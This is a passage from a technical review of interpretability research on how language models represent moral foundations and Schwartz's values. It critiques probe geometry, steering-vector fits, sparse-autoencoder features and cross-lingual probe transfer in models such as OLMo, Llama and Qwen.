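If the directions for different misfortunes were nearly perpendicular to one another and to the moral axis, the case for a moral component would be much stronger. If they shared an axis that pointed the same way as the moral one, the moral axis might represent that something bad or upsetting has happened, whether or not anyone did wrong. If they shared an axis that pointed elsewhere, this would suggest that any family of related concepts has a common part and that morality is one example among many.

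### When the shared part appears

Ai2 published 37 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B. Reblitz-Richardson found the six directions again at each checkpoint and averaged the cosines between them over layers 6 to 15.

| Training step | Average cosine | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
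| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

He concludes that the arrangement of the foundations stabilizes before probe accuracy levels off. The table supports this only modestly. Accuracy rose by ten points between steps 2,000 and 5,000 while the cosine rose by only 0.03, but both were at or near their peak by step 5,000.

Part of the early rise may also be a measurement effect. When a probe performs at chance, its direction is mostly noise, and random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The average cosine would therefore rise as the probes began to perform above chance, even if the similarity between the underlying directions had not changed since they first appeared.

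The later decline from 0.34 to 0.29 is harder to explain this way, because accuracy barely changed. It corresponds to a fall in the shared fraction from 45% to 41%. This suggests that the model first learns something general about moral text and then slowly sharpens the differences between foundations. The decline is small, though. An earlier version of the analysis, which did not fix the probes' random seed, produced false jumps between 0.28 and 0.38, twice the size of the decline.

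### Why five dimensions from six directions prove little

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions" at every layer of all three models. This may be weaker evidence for several moral values than it seems. He subtracts the average of the six directions from each of them, then counts how many principal components it takes to reach 90% of the remaining variance. The subtraction makes the six vectors add up to zero, so they can span at most five dimensions.

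Almost any six directions reach this count, including random ones and those from the untrained model at step 0, where the probes performed at chance. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this, and says that the count rules out collapse but can't distinguish integration from isolation.

Even that seems too generous. Suppose all pairs have a cosine of 0.99, a clear case of collapse. Subtracting the average leaves six tiny remainders, spread evenly over five dimensions with 20% of the variance in each. Four components reach only 80%, so the count is five. Six noisy estimates of a single moral direction would give much the same result. The evidence against collapse in OLMo comes from the cosines, not the component count.

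### Comparisons that hide the shared part

Comparing texts about care with texts about the other foundations also subtracts an average, which removes the part they share, as in the earlier toy examples.

In a hypothetical model, the average activation for each of five moral foundations, measured relative to neutral text, is the sum of a shared part and a part unique to that foundation. The unique parts each have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part.

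| Length of shared part | Cosine between foundations, each compared with neutral text | Cosine between foundations, each compared with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −0.25 |

The last column is the same in every row because subtracting the average of the other four foundations from care removes the shared part, whatever its length. What remains is care's own part minus a quarter of each of the others, so the result is always −1/(k − 1) for k foundations, the same figure that centring forces on questionnaire scores. A researcher who used only this comparison would see five well-separated foundations even in a model whose foundations were 99% alike.

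Yu and colleagues make two comparisons, and this affects the one that contrasts each foundation with the other four. The other, which contrasts each foundation with breaches of social convention, keeps the shared part but may exaggerate it. They subtract the same set of breaches from all five foundations, so anything peculiar to those sentences enters all five directions, as happened when the non-moral concepts shared one neutral set. Neither comparison can establish how much the foundations have in common.

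### Reddit posts in seven base models

The study by Yu and colleagues has the advantage of covering seven base models: Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) and Mistral-7B. In each model, they scored Reddit posts on the directions that contrast foundations with breaches of convention, and compared the scores of posts about a foundation with those of baseline posts.

Their measure is a standardized Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's, in units of the standard deviation within groups. In all 35 combinations of model and foundation, the posts about the foundation scored higher at the selected layer. The distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, and the largest was for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B.

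These effects are modest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two groups overlap by about 94% at a distance of 0.16 and by 72% at 0.71. At the low end, a random post about the foundation scores higher than a random baseline post only a little more than 55% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B had the clearest separation, with an average of 66% over the five foundations.

Yu and colleagues made two choices that make their results look better than they would in ordinary use. First, they report the layer with the greatest separation, which they selected using the same posts they report results on, and they exclude layers where the scores had the wrong sign. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, loyalty scores stayed near the baseline throughout the late layers. Second, they kept only posts that annotators had confidently assigned to a single foundation. This gives clean labels but removes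 posts that mix loyalty with fairness or care with sanctity, which are the hardest cases for the claim that the values are separate.

The main difficulty is that the test compares moral posts with baseline posts. A model with a single moral axis would pass it for all five foundations, because posts about care, loyalty and sanctity would all score above the baseline on that axis. The 35 positive results therefore show that base models learn some information about moral content from pretraining alone, but not that this information comes in five kinds.

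In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the sanctity and authority foundations were 0.82 standard deviations apart, which is hard to explain with a single axis of moral content. But loyalty and authority were at most 0.27 apart in all 14 models, base and instruction-tuned, and Yu and colleagues call them a "near-collapsed pair". On this evidence, the models distinguish more than one kind of moral content, but possibly fewer than five.

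The same pair, loyalty and authority, had the highest cosine in Reblitz-Richardson's data at layer 7, but at 0.33 it was far from collapse. The two findings may be compatible. His cosine comes from carefully written sentences, whereas people on Reddit may write about the two values similarly, or annotators may have trouble telling them apart.

### Probes that fail confidently

Xu and colleagues tested each of their five ETHICS probes on the other four parts of the benchmark, which gives a five-by-five table of accuracies for each model. They argue that if a model had one dimension of acceptability, every probe would have learned it and would transfer equally well to all the other parts.

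Some probes transferred better than others. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the deontology probe reached an accuracy of 0.67 on virtue ethics, while the commonsense probe reached only 0.51 on justice, which is about chance. Xu and colleagues took these figures from a layer 65% of the way through the model because transfer between parts was best there, so transfer at a typical layer would be worse.

They conclude that the model does not reduce ethics to one good-bad dimension. But transfer between these questions should be uneven even in a model that does. On a justice item, "yes" means that the scenario is just, and therefore good. On a virtue item, "yes" means that the behaviour reflects a given trait, which can be a vice, so "yes" is the right answer when cruel behaviour is described as cruel. A probe that measured goodness perfectly would get such items wrong, and that failure would not show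 how many moral dimensions the model has.

The probes' confidence also stayed high when they were wrong. For some transfers, the average gap between a probe's confidence and its accuracy exceeded 0.4. Xu and colleagues describe the representations as entangled, meaning that transfer is partial and that the representations share enough features for a probe to give high-confidence outputs on the wrong kind of question.

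A simpler explanation is a misplaced cut-off, the problem that Reblitz-Richardson's probes had with stories. Suppose a commonsense probe gives unacceptable acts a score of −3 and acceptable ones a score of 3, which it converts into probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. Suppose also that the different wording of questions about justice raises every score by 6. Unjust scenarios now score 3 and just ones score 9, giving probabilities of 0.95 and more than 0.99. The probe therefore classifies every scenario as just. It is right half the time with an average confidence of 0.98, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.48.

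Yet this probe ranks every just scenario above every unjust one, and the model in the example has only one axis. Reporting how well each probe ranks the items, as well as how often it classifies them correctly, would show whether the same thing happened here.

All six models received the same items but failed in different places, so the questions alone can't explain the differences. Virtue ethics stood apart from the other parts in both Qwen models, at 7 and 72 billion parameters, while in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B the commonsense probe failed on every other part. Xu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's pattern might reflect Chinese ideas about common sense, but that seems doubtful because Qwen also comes from a Chinese developer and shows a different pattern. The models clearly differ in how they process these questions, but the difference could lie in how they represent the answer options.

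### What separability implies about human morality

Yu and colleagues count the separation between foundations as support for pluralist theories of human morality over harm-based ones. They reason that a model trained only on human language isn't designed to support either theory, so the structure it learns probably comes from the language and presumably reflects people's moral concepts.

The weak step is inferring differences in what makes acts wrong from differences in language. A model trained on insurance claims would learn to separate fires, floods and thefts, because claims about fires mention smoke and claims about thefts mention broken locks. An insurer may still care only about how much money the customer lost in each case, so separate directions for fire and theft would not show that there are several irreducible kinds of loss.

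Moral texts differ in the same way. Stories about loyalty involve teams, families and countries, while stories about sanctity involve bodies and food. A model has to track these topics to predict the next word, whichever theory of morality is true. The test materials add to the problem because psychologists wrote the original vignettes to illustrate separate foundations, and annotators sorted the Reddit posts into the same categories.

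A pluralist could reply that people would not write about loyalty and sanctity so differently unless they were different moral concerns. The models' success should count slightly in favour of pluralism, which would have looked worse if they had been unable to tell the foundations apart even on clear examples. But it does little to decide between the two theories, because Schein and Gray's theory also allows for distinct varieties of value.

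Yu and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper. In an appendix, they warn against reading the relations between foundations as a direct test of whether Moral Foundations Theory describes human cognition. In the limitations section, they say it is unclear how the geometry relates to dyadic morality.

The shared component is compatible with both the harm theory and pluralism. Schein and Gray expect harm to be a common element in all moral judgments, and pluralists can accept a common element as long as it is something like wrongness or moral relevance. Distinguishing these explanations would require scenes that people judge equally wrong but unequally harmful, and others that they judge equally harmful but unequally wrong. If scores along the shared axis followed harm in both sets, that would be evidence that the model's common moral dimension is harm. The result might not extend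 to people, because the model learned from text, and people may judge wrongs partly by feelings, such as disgust, that their writing doesn't fully record.

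## Are the values arranged as human value theories predict?

Theories of human values predict which values are close together and which conflict. Researchers can compare these predictions with the angles between the directions that represent those values in a model. In several open models, the directions for Schwartz's values moderately match the circular arrangement he proposed. There is weaker evidence that the moral foundations form the predicted individualizing and binding groups. One study found these groups and another did not, and neither tested enough foundations to settle the question.

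### Turning a circle into predictions

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, ran the most detailed test of Schwartz's circle. They used 20 values, namely the 19 on Schwartz's revised list plus objectivity. Spacing 20 values evenly around a circle puts 18 degrees between neighbours, and the predicted similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them:

predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps), counting the shorter way round.

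For power over people, this gives predictions such as these:

| Other value | Steps away | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Power over resources | 1 | 0.95 |
| Personal security | 3 | 0.59 |
| Tradition | 5 | 0 |
| Caring for one's own group | 10 | −1 |

For the model, the researchers extract one vector per value, subtract the average of all 20 vectors from each, and calculate the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. They subtract the average because the theory predicts a negative similarity for 90 pairs, and few cosines would be negative if the vectors had a large part in common. As in the earlier comparisons between foundations, subtracting the average also hides how much the values share, so the test covers only the pattern of their differences.

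Abootorabi and colleagues then compare the two sets of numbers by rank correlation, which ignores the size of the cosines and uses only their order. Suppose the measured cosines for the four pairs in the table are 0.30, 0.05, 0.10 and −0.20. The theory ranks the pairs 1, 2, 3, 4, and the model ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. With n pairs and a difference of d between the two ranks of each pair, the correlation is

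1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The correlation is high even though the cosine for caring is nowhere near −1.

A perfectly humanlike model would probably still score below 1, because the even spacing is a simplification and people's questionnaire answers reproduce the circle only approximately.

### How well the vectors fit

The test used about 26,000 items, each with a question, one answer that expresses a value and one that does not. Most of the value-laden answers came from human-written arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers. Abootorabi and colleagues sampled 200 items for each value.

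They obtained the vectors in several ways. The simplest is to subtract the mean activation for neutral answers from the mean activation for value-laden answers. A related method first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and builds the vector from those features. Three other methods search for a vector that makes the model favour the value-laden answer, without using the difference between activations. As a baseline, they also used the average activation for each value without subtracting the average for neutral answers.

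These are the rank correlations with the circle for the base model Qwen3.5-9B, along with the results of three checks:

| Vectors | Original sample | New sample | Paraphrased texts | Fewer texts with several values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Best of the three output-optimised methods | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

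None of the correlations for the output-optimised vectors was statistically significant. Yet adding these vectors to this model increased its choice of value-laden answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 points for difference in means. A vector can evidently change a model's answers without being related to other vectors as the theory predicts. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that optimisation finds shortcuts, because any vector that raises the probability of the right answer satisfies the objective. These vectors also have less predictable effects on values other than the target, which matters for steering.

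The difference in means probably fits better than the raw activations because both answers in an item respond to the same question. Subtracting one answer's activations from the other's removes much of what the question contributes, such as its topic.

### What a correlation of 0.5 leaves unexplained

A rank correlation of 0.51 means that the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks (0.51² = 0.26). If two pairs of values were chosen at random, the theory's ranking of which pair is more alike would match the model's roughly two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing.

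The other three quarters could be sampling noise, uneven spacing around the circle, or a real difference between the model and people. Correlating the cosines from the original sample with those from the new sample would help separate these explanations. If the correlation were high, the departures from the circle would be stable features of the model.

The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, makes the result look more certain than it is. Its calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, but each of the 20 vectors appears in 19 of them. A safer test would shuffle the names of the values many times and count how often a random order fits as well as Schwartz's. A correlation near 0.5 would very likely still be significant, but with a larger p-value.

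Overlap between the texts is a more serious worry. The collection yielded about 25,500 items from 9,324 arguments, so each argument appears under almost three values on average. Two values that share arguments will get similar vectors whatever the model represents. If the activation differences for individual arguments were pure noise, two values with 30% of their arguments in common would still have a cosine of up to 0.30. People who label an argument with one kind of benevolence presumably often add the other kind, or a neighbouring value such as equality, so values close together on the circle may share more arguments.

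The last column of the table partly addresses this problem. Abootorabi and colleagues chose arguments with a single label where they could, which made about half of the sample single-label, and the correlations fell by about a third. They point out that the figure for raw activations fell too, and attribute the decline partly to the change of sample. But the raw activations came from the same overlapping arguments, so less overlap would lower both figures. The remaining correlations are still well above zero, and a sample in which no argument appeared twice would show how much of them remains without the overlap.

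The paraphrase check rules out dependence on particular wording, but a paraphrased argument keeps its subject. For example, arguments about personal security and arguments about the security of society may both discuss crime. A word-count classifier, like the baseline Reblitz-Richardson used for his probes, would show how much of the circle comes from such overlaps in subject.

### Larger and newer models

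With difference in means, the fit improved with size within each family. In the Qwen3.5 base models it rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.34 at 2 billion, 0.41 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 9 billion. In Gemma 3 it rose from 0.13 at 1 billion to 0.41 at 12 billion. Raw activations showed no steady trend with size. The fit was weaker in the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B than in the base version. Size mattered less across families, since Qwen3.5-4B, at 0.41, did slightly better than Gemma-4-31B, at 0.38.

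Abootorabi and colleagues also conclude that newer families arrange values more faithfully, citing a rise from 0.20 in Falcon-7B to 0.32 in Mistral-7B, 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 in Qwen3.5-9B. But in their comparison of steering methods, the same method scores 0.50 on Llama-3.1-8B, which would put that model ahead of the newer Qwen3.5-9B. They also claim that Qwen models do better than Gemma models of similar size, but Gemma-3-12B scored 0.41 and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.31. The trend with size looks more reliable than any ranking of families.

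### Do the foundations form two groups?

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the individualizing and binding foundations form two groups, which is a coarser prediction than Schwartz's. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with his six directions in OLMo, counting liberty as individualizing alongside care and fairness. He averaged the cosines between directions in the same group and subtracted the average cosine between directions in different groups.

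At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, pairs of foundations in the same group have an average cosine of 0.265, and pairs in different groups have an average of 0.260, so the predicted grouping makes almost no difference. The test compared this difference with the result for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions, including the predicted one, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

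The theory's division never ranked higher than fourth in OLMo-2 1B. Across layers, p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 in that model and from 0.30 to 0.90 in OLMo-2 7B. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the directions, no layer of either model, or of OLMoE-1B-7B, produced the two groups. He rightly describes this as an absence of evidence, since the test could have missed a small effect.

The cosines are more informative than the p-values. At layer 7, the two averages differ by only about 0.03 even for the best-fitting division, so no division into two groups of three describes the six directions well.

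Resampling the sentence pairs would give a confidence interval for the theory's division that doesn't depend on the number of possible groupings. The interval would show whether the data are compatible with a moderately large effect.

### Care and sanctity

The clustering produced one recurrent pattern, the pairing of care and sanctity. They shared a cluster in 10 of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B and were the most stable pairing in OLMoE. This pairing crosses the boundary between individualizing foundations, such as care, and binding foundations, such as sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection, of people from harm and of sacred things from degradation. The pairing presumably also fits Schein and Gray's view, since they count spiritual defilement as a kind of harm.

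Care and sanctity fell in the same cluster in ten of 16 layers, but this is weaker evidence of a link between them than it appears. If six foundations were split at random into two clusters of three, any given pair would share a cluster 40% of the time, and the most frequent of the 15 pairs would usually exceed that rate. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so the 16 layers provide far fewer than 16 independent tests. At layer 7, the cosine between care and sanctity is 0.23, below the average for all pairs, and care clustered with fairness instead.

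The pairing persisted when Reblitz-Richardson changed how he generated and filtered the neutral sentences, which counts in its favour. It would be more convincing if it also appeared in another developer's model.

### Why two studies disagree

Abootorabi and colleagues did find the two groups. They used the revised theory, in which care and equality are the individualizing foundations and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity are the binding ones. They built their texts from 1,200 Reddit posts, 200 per foundation, on which at least three annotators had agreed. With difference in means, the average cosine similarity was higher within groups than between them, by 0.097 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.104 in Llama-3.1-8B. This gap was about 0.001 for raw activations and between −0.03 and 0.03 for the output-optimised vectors.

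This difference has no reported p-value. Six foundations can form a group of two and a group of four in 15 ways, so a test like Reblitz-Richardson's could not have produced a p-value below 1/15, or 0.067. The positive result has the same weakness as the negative one. Finding it in two models adds some support, but less than two independent studies would, because both models received the same texts.

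The estimator probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Reblitz-Richardson repeated his analysis with difference in means and again found no sign of the two groups.

The choice of foundations may explain much of the discrepancy. In his data, liberty is closer to loyalty and authority (0.32 for both) than to care (0.22) or fairness (0.24), perhaps because sentences about oppression tend to feature people in power. Abootorabi and colleagues did not include liberty, and leaving it out of the layer-7 cosines raises the difference between the two averages from 0.005 to 0.04. Subtracting the average direction first, as they do for the Schwartz values, brings the difference to about 0.05, roughly half of what they found.

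Without liberty, the theory's division ranks second of ten, just behind one that groups care with sanctity. The top division ranks first mainly because fairness, loyalty and authority are close to one another, with cosines of 0.29 to 0.33, so care and sanctity may be grouped together only because neither is close to the other three. These findings rely on rounded cosines from a single layer and on dropping liberty after seeing the results, so they are hypotheses to test in another study.

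The treatment of fairness could also matter, because the older category mixes equality with proportionality, which the revised theory places in different groups. A direction for fairness as a whole would lie somewhere between the two groups and blur the boundary.

The studies also used different texts. Reblitz-Richardson used short, carefully matched sentences, while Abootorabi and colleagues started from Reddit posts. If people on Reddit write about loyalty and authority in similar ways, as the results of Yu and colleagues suggest they may, the binding group will look more coherent in Reddit posts than in purpose-written sentences. This would greatly affect Abootorabi and colleagues' measure, because six of its seven within-group pairs come from the binding group.

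Finally, the studies used models from different developers. Running both sets of texts through the same model would be an easy way to find out whether the results differ because of the texts or the models.

### Across languages

If a moral direction reflects the concept and not the English words for it, it should also work on texts in other languages. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues reported early evidence for a general direction of this kind in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They used XLM-R, an older multilingual model that produces representations of text instead of writing replies, and five single-language models, one each for English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. They inserted verbs such as "steal" and "thank" into questions like "Should I [verb]?" and found the axis along which the representations varied most.

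Scores on this axis agreed well across languages. Within XLM-R, the correlations ranged from 0.78 between Czech and Arabic to 0.95 between English and German. The single-language models agreed about as closely with one another (0.86 to 0.92), so the agreement doesn't depend on one network handling all the languages. It may depend partly on the extra training the researchers gave every model to improve its sentence representations, because that training used translations of the same English dataset.

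The axis represents only good and bad in general, and confusion between words sometimes distorted its scores. XLM-R gave a positive score to the German for "pure poison", probably because "Gift", the German word for poison, means a present in English. When Hämmerl and colleagues used the axis to score statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the resulting profiles did not match the average answers of people in the corresponding countries.

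In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied each moral foundation separately in Llama-3.1. They had Gemini 3 Pro write sentences around words from an English and a Chinese dictionary of moral terms, with a virtuous and a vicious ending for each opening. They then trained ten probes per language, one for the virtue and one for the vice of each foundation, and tested each probe on the other language.

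| Result of the transfer | Categories |
|---|---|
| Good in both directions | sanctity (vice) |
| Better from Chinese to English | care, loyalty (vice), fairness (virtue) |
| Better from English to Chinese | sanctity (virtue), authority (virtue) |
| Poor in both directions | fairness (vice), loyalty (virtue), authority (vice) |

The clearest case of a shared representation is degradation, the vice of sanctity. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a core of disgust common to all cultures. The asymmetries between the Chinese and English probes were large, at about 28 percentage points for care, 29 for betrayal, 30 for the virtue of sanctity and 22 for the virtue of authority. Hu and colleagues interpret these as differences in how broad the concepts are in each language. On their account, the Chinese representation of care includes the Confucian ideal of *ren* (benevolence), so a Chinese probe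 detects English examples of care but an English probe misses some Chinese ones.

But a misplaced cut-off, which affected Reblitz-Richardson's probes on stories, can also make one language transfer better than the other, even when both use the same axis. Suppose English sentences score 2 if they concern care and 0 otherwise, while Chinese sentences score 6 and 0. The English probe sets its cut-off at 1 and the Chinese probe at 3. The English probe then classifies every Chinese sentence correctly, but the Chinese probe puts every English sentence below its cut-off and so misclassifies all those about care. Hu and colleagues' reasoning would imply that English has the broader concept of care, although the two languages differ only in how high their sentences about care score on the axis.

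The training sets also differed in size, with 11,014 sentences in Chinese and 4,208 in English, and the two dictionaries drew the boundaries between foundations in different places. A Chinese idiom for refusing bribes counts as loyalty, though in English it would fit fairness more naturally. Examples of the authority vice include joining a protest in Chinese and spreading heresies in English. When the same label covers such different acts, we should expect poor transfer whatever the model's representations are like.

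Translating one set of sentences into the other language would remove the differences between the dictionaries, and checking how well each probe ranks the sentences would avoid the problem with cut-offs. A researcher could also test whether the foundations have the same arrangement in both languages by calculating the cosines between foundations separately in English and Chinese, then comparing the two sets by rank correlation, as Abootorabi and colleagues compared their cosines with the circle.

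## Can the list of values be found from the model itself?

A probe can find only the values named in its training labels. If a researcher sorts texts into the five moral foundations, the probes will find five directions, even if the model divides moral content into three kinds or twelve. Many of the dilemmas that researchers give to models involve honesty, but honesty is not one of the five foundations, so studies based on the foundations have no direction for it.

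Researchers have tried to derive more of the list from models, either by splitting activations into parts without using moral labels or by collecting value words from models' answers and grouping them. Both methods have revealed distinctions that the standard lists lack, but neither has yet produced a list independent of human theories, because researchers still use those theories when they select features, write prompts or name the groups.

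### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder, which Abootorabi and colleagues used to build some of their value vectors, splits each activation h into features from its dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current activation, and b is a constant. Training pushes the sum to match the activation closely while keeping nearly every f at zero. The autoencoder that Yu and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features for an activation of 4,096 numbers, and about 64 of those features are active for a typical token.

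Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: physical injury (1, 0), sadness (0, 1) and bullying (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be 3 units of injury plus 4 of sadness, or 5 units of bullying. Both are exact, but a sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it would tend to represent the activation as bullying alone.

The autoencoder is trained without labels for which texts are moral, so the researcher has to search its dictionary for moral features. Yu and colleagues already had a direction for each foundation, contrasting it with breaches of social convention, and at every fourth layer they took the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to that direction. If the care direction in the example is (0.8, 0.6), the cosines are 0.80 for injury, 0.60 for sadness and 0.96 for bullying, so bullying would rank first.

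Such a search would find some similarity by chance alone. In 4,096 dimensions, the best ten of 131,000 random directions would have an average cosine of about 0.06 with any given direction. Yu and colleagues therefore compared their results with a random baseline, and the features in both Llama models exceeded it at every layer tested.

To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers ran 50,000 web documents through the model and kept the 40 that activated the feature most strongly. GPT-5.1 read a short passage around the point of strongest activation in each document, described the common pattern and assigned a moral foundation if the evidence was strong. Five experts in Moral Foundations Theory checked the features that received a foundation and corrected about 8% of cases.

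### What the features respond to

These are the numbers of features that Yu and colleagues list under each foundation:

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that broad moral foundations consist of finer parts. Their main example is that care in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divides into physical suffering and emotional distress. One feature responds to graphic descriptions of suffering. But their table lists the feature they cite for emotional distress as an authority feature, described as "organizational management systems, methods, and processes". The closest match in the table responds to tragedies such as school shootings, which involve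 both kinds of harm. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a better example. It has one care feature for the condemnation of bullying and coercion and another for definitions of empathy and compassion.

Individual entries in these tables also need caution because some may have been copied incorrectly. Two care features in the base Llama model have the same layer and identifying number as two in the instruction-tuned model. The two models' dictionaries were trained separately and their numbering is unrelated, so a match by chance is very unlikely.

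Many of the features seem to represent topics more than values. The care features include one for low-calorie food and one for natural disasters, a fairness feature responds to the grading of medical evidence, and an authority feature responds to job titles containing "assistant". Natural disasters hurt people without anyone doing wrong, so a feature for them could be part of a direction for suffering in general. A control for emotional charge, which is missing from Reblitz-Richardson's work, would help resolve this ambiguity.

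The search found no feature in any of the four models that could be confidently labeled as loyalty. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited sample of documents, which may have contained too few clear cases of loyalty. That could be right, but the search started with features close to the loyalty direction and still found none. Loyalty was also the foundation that their directions separated least well on Reddit, so the models may represent it less distinctly than the other foundations.

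### Where in the model the features appear

The layer with the closest match differed between model families. In Llama, similarity peaked in the middle of the network for all five foundations, at layer 19 in the base model and layer 15 in the instruction-tuned one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, similarity was high at layer 3, fell in the middle layers and peaked at layer 23. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it stayed low from layer 7 to layer 35 and rose sharply at layer 39.

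Yu and colleagues suggest that different architectures may form moral concepts at different depths. But they tested only two models per family, so the pattern could also come from the autoencoders. Different teams trained these on different text, and the dictionary for Qwen3-30B-A3B has 32,768 features, a quarter as many as the Llama dictionaries.

The same problem affects their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. Fairness and loyalty had the closest matches in base Llama, while care and sanctity had the closest in the instruction-tuned version. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference to instruction tuning, but it could also come from the different autoencoders used for the two versions. Using one autoencoder for both models would help separate these explanations, if it reconstructed both models' activations well.

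### How the labels return

The dictionary comes from the model's activations alone, but this search can't discover a foundation that is missing from the list. Yu and colleagues considered only features close to one of five directions, and those directions came from texts that people had sorted by foundation. A feature for broken promises might be equally active in stories about loyalty and stories about breaches of convention. Subtracting one set's activations from the other's would then cancel it out, and the search would miss it.

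GPT-5.1 could also label features only with one of the five foundations or "none", so it could not have labelled a feature that responded to lying as "honesty". A more open search would take every feature that is more active in moral texts than in matched neutral ones, describe each without a list of foundations, and group the features by how often they are active together.

Counting the features would still not give the number of moral dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report how many features it takes to control which country Gemma-2-2B associates with a city. For three types of autoencoder, trained on the same layer with about 65,000 features each, the counts were 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654. The count therefore varied more than fourfold with the type of autoencoder. These counts cover many countries, and controlling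 a single concept such as France would presumably take far fewer features. But if care is also spread over many features, the ten nearest to its direction may be an unrepresentative sample, and whether it divides into two parts or five may depend on the autoencoder.

A clear description doesn't guarantee that a feature has a consistent effect either. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. The changes rarely lined up along a single direction, even for features with a clear meaning. They also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with partly random, untrained components did about as well on some standard tests as fully trained ones. This worry applies somewhat less to the features Yu and colleagues selected, because adding them to activations changed the models' questionnaire answers.

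### Taking one direction apart

A general dictionary has to cover everything the model reads. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead train a very small autoencoder on the differences that make up a single direction.

Suppose half of a researcher's loyalty sentences are about families and half are about countries. Compared with neutral sentences, the family ones shift the activation by (2, 0) and the country ones by (0, 2). The difference in means is (1, 1), which matches neither kind of sentence. An autoencoder trained on the separate shifts could recover the two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

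Hiramatsu and colleagues pair each token's activation from the target texts with the most similar activation from the comparison texts, and take the difference. Their autoencoder has only 16 features and uses about four of them to represent each difference. It has no constant term and feature strengths can't be negative, so it represents every difference as a sum of positive amounts of the features. To interpret a feature, the researchers add it to the model's activations and have another language model compare the resulting replies with ordinary ones. This describes how the feature changes the output, whereas the texts that activate it most strongly show only what activates it.

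Tests of the method used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with medical and unsafe texts, but did not cover moral foundations. The "unsafe" direction split into parts such as hacking, explosives, propaganda and emotional manipulation. Another part made the model call a request illegal, which is nearly the opposite of what the label suggests. A direction labelled "loyalty" could likewise contain a part that makes the model condemn blind loyalty.

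The parts usually had more uniform effects than the whole direction. Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that each intervention introduced into 128 replies, then measured how similar those concepts were. At the middle layer of Llama, the average similarity was 0.19 for the whole unsafe direction and 0.55 for its parts. The parts had a higher average similarity in seven of eight comparisons. Some of the gain came from selection, because the researchers discarded features that language-model judges found irrelevant, unclear or redundant. The same selection improved a random set of differences.

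Between two and seven parts survived, depending on the model, layer and texts, so the method doesn't yield a fixed number. Most of these parts were topics. The method might well separate loyalty to family from loyalty to country, as Zakharin and Bates had to do for people's questionnaire answers, but that wouldn't show that the model treats them as different moral concerns.

The method might be more informative if applied to all the foundations together. A researcher could pool the differences between moral sentences and their matched neutral ones, then train the autoencoder on them without labelling them by foundation. If some features then corresponded to individual foundations, such as care or loyalty, and another was active for every foundation, this would support the combination of separate and shared parts that Reblitz-Richardson found with labelled directions.

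### Collecting value words from answers

Psychologists have long derived lists of traits and values from vocabulary, assuming that people coin words for the differences that matter to them. They gather words from a dictionary, remove near-synonyms and ask people to rate themselves on the rest. Factor analysis then finds groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together.

Hoover, Horton and Dehghani applied part of this approach to neural networks in *The Meanings of Morality*. They factor-analysed the vectors that a network had learned for moral words, and also studied the structure of values in people's free responses. The result partly matched Moral Foundations Theory.

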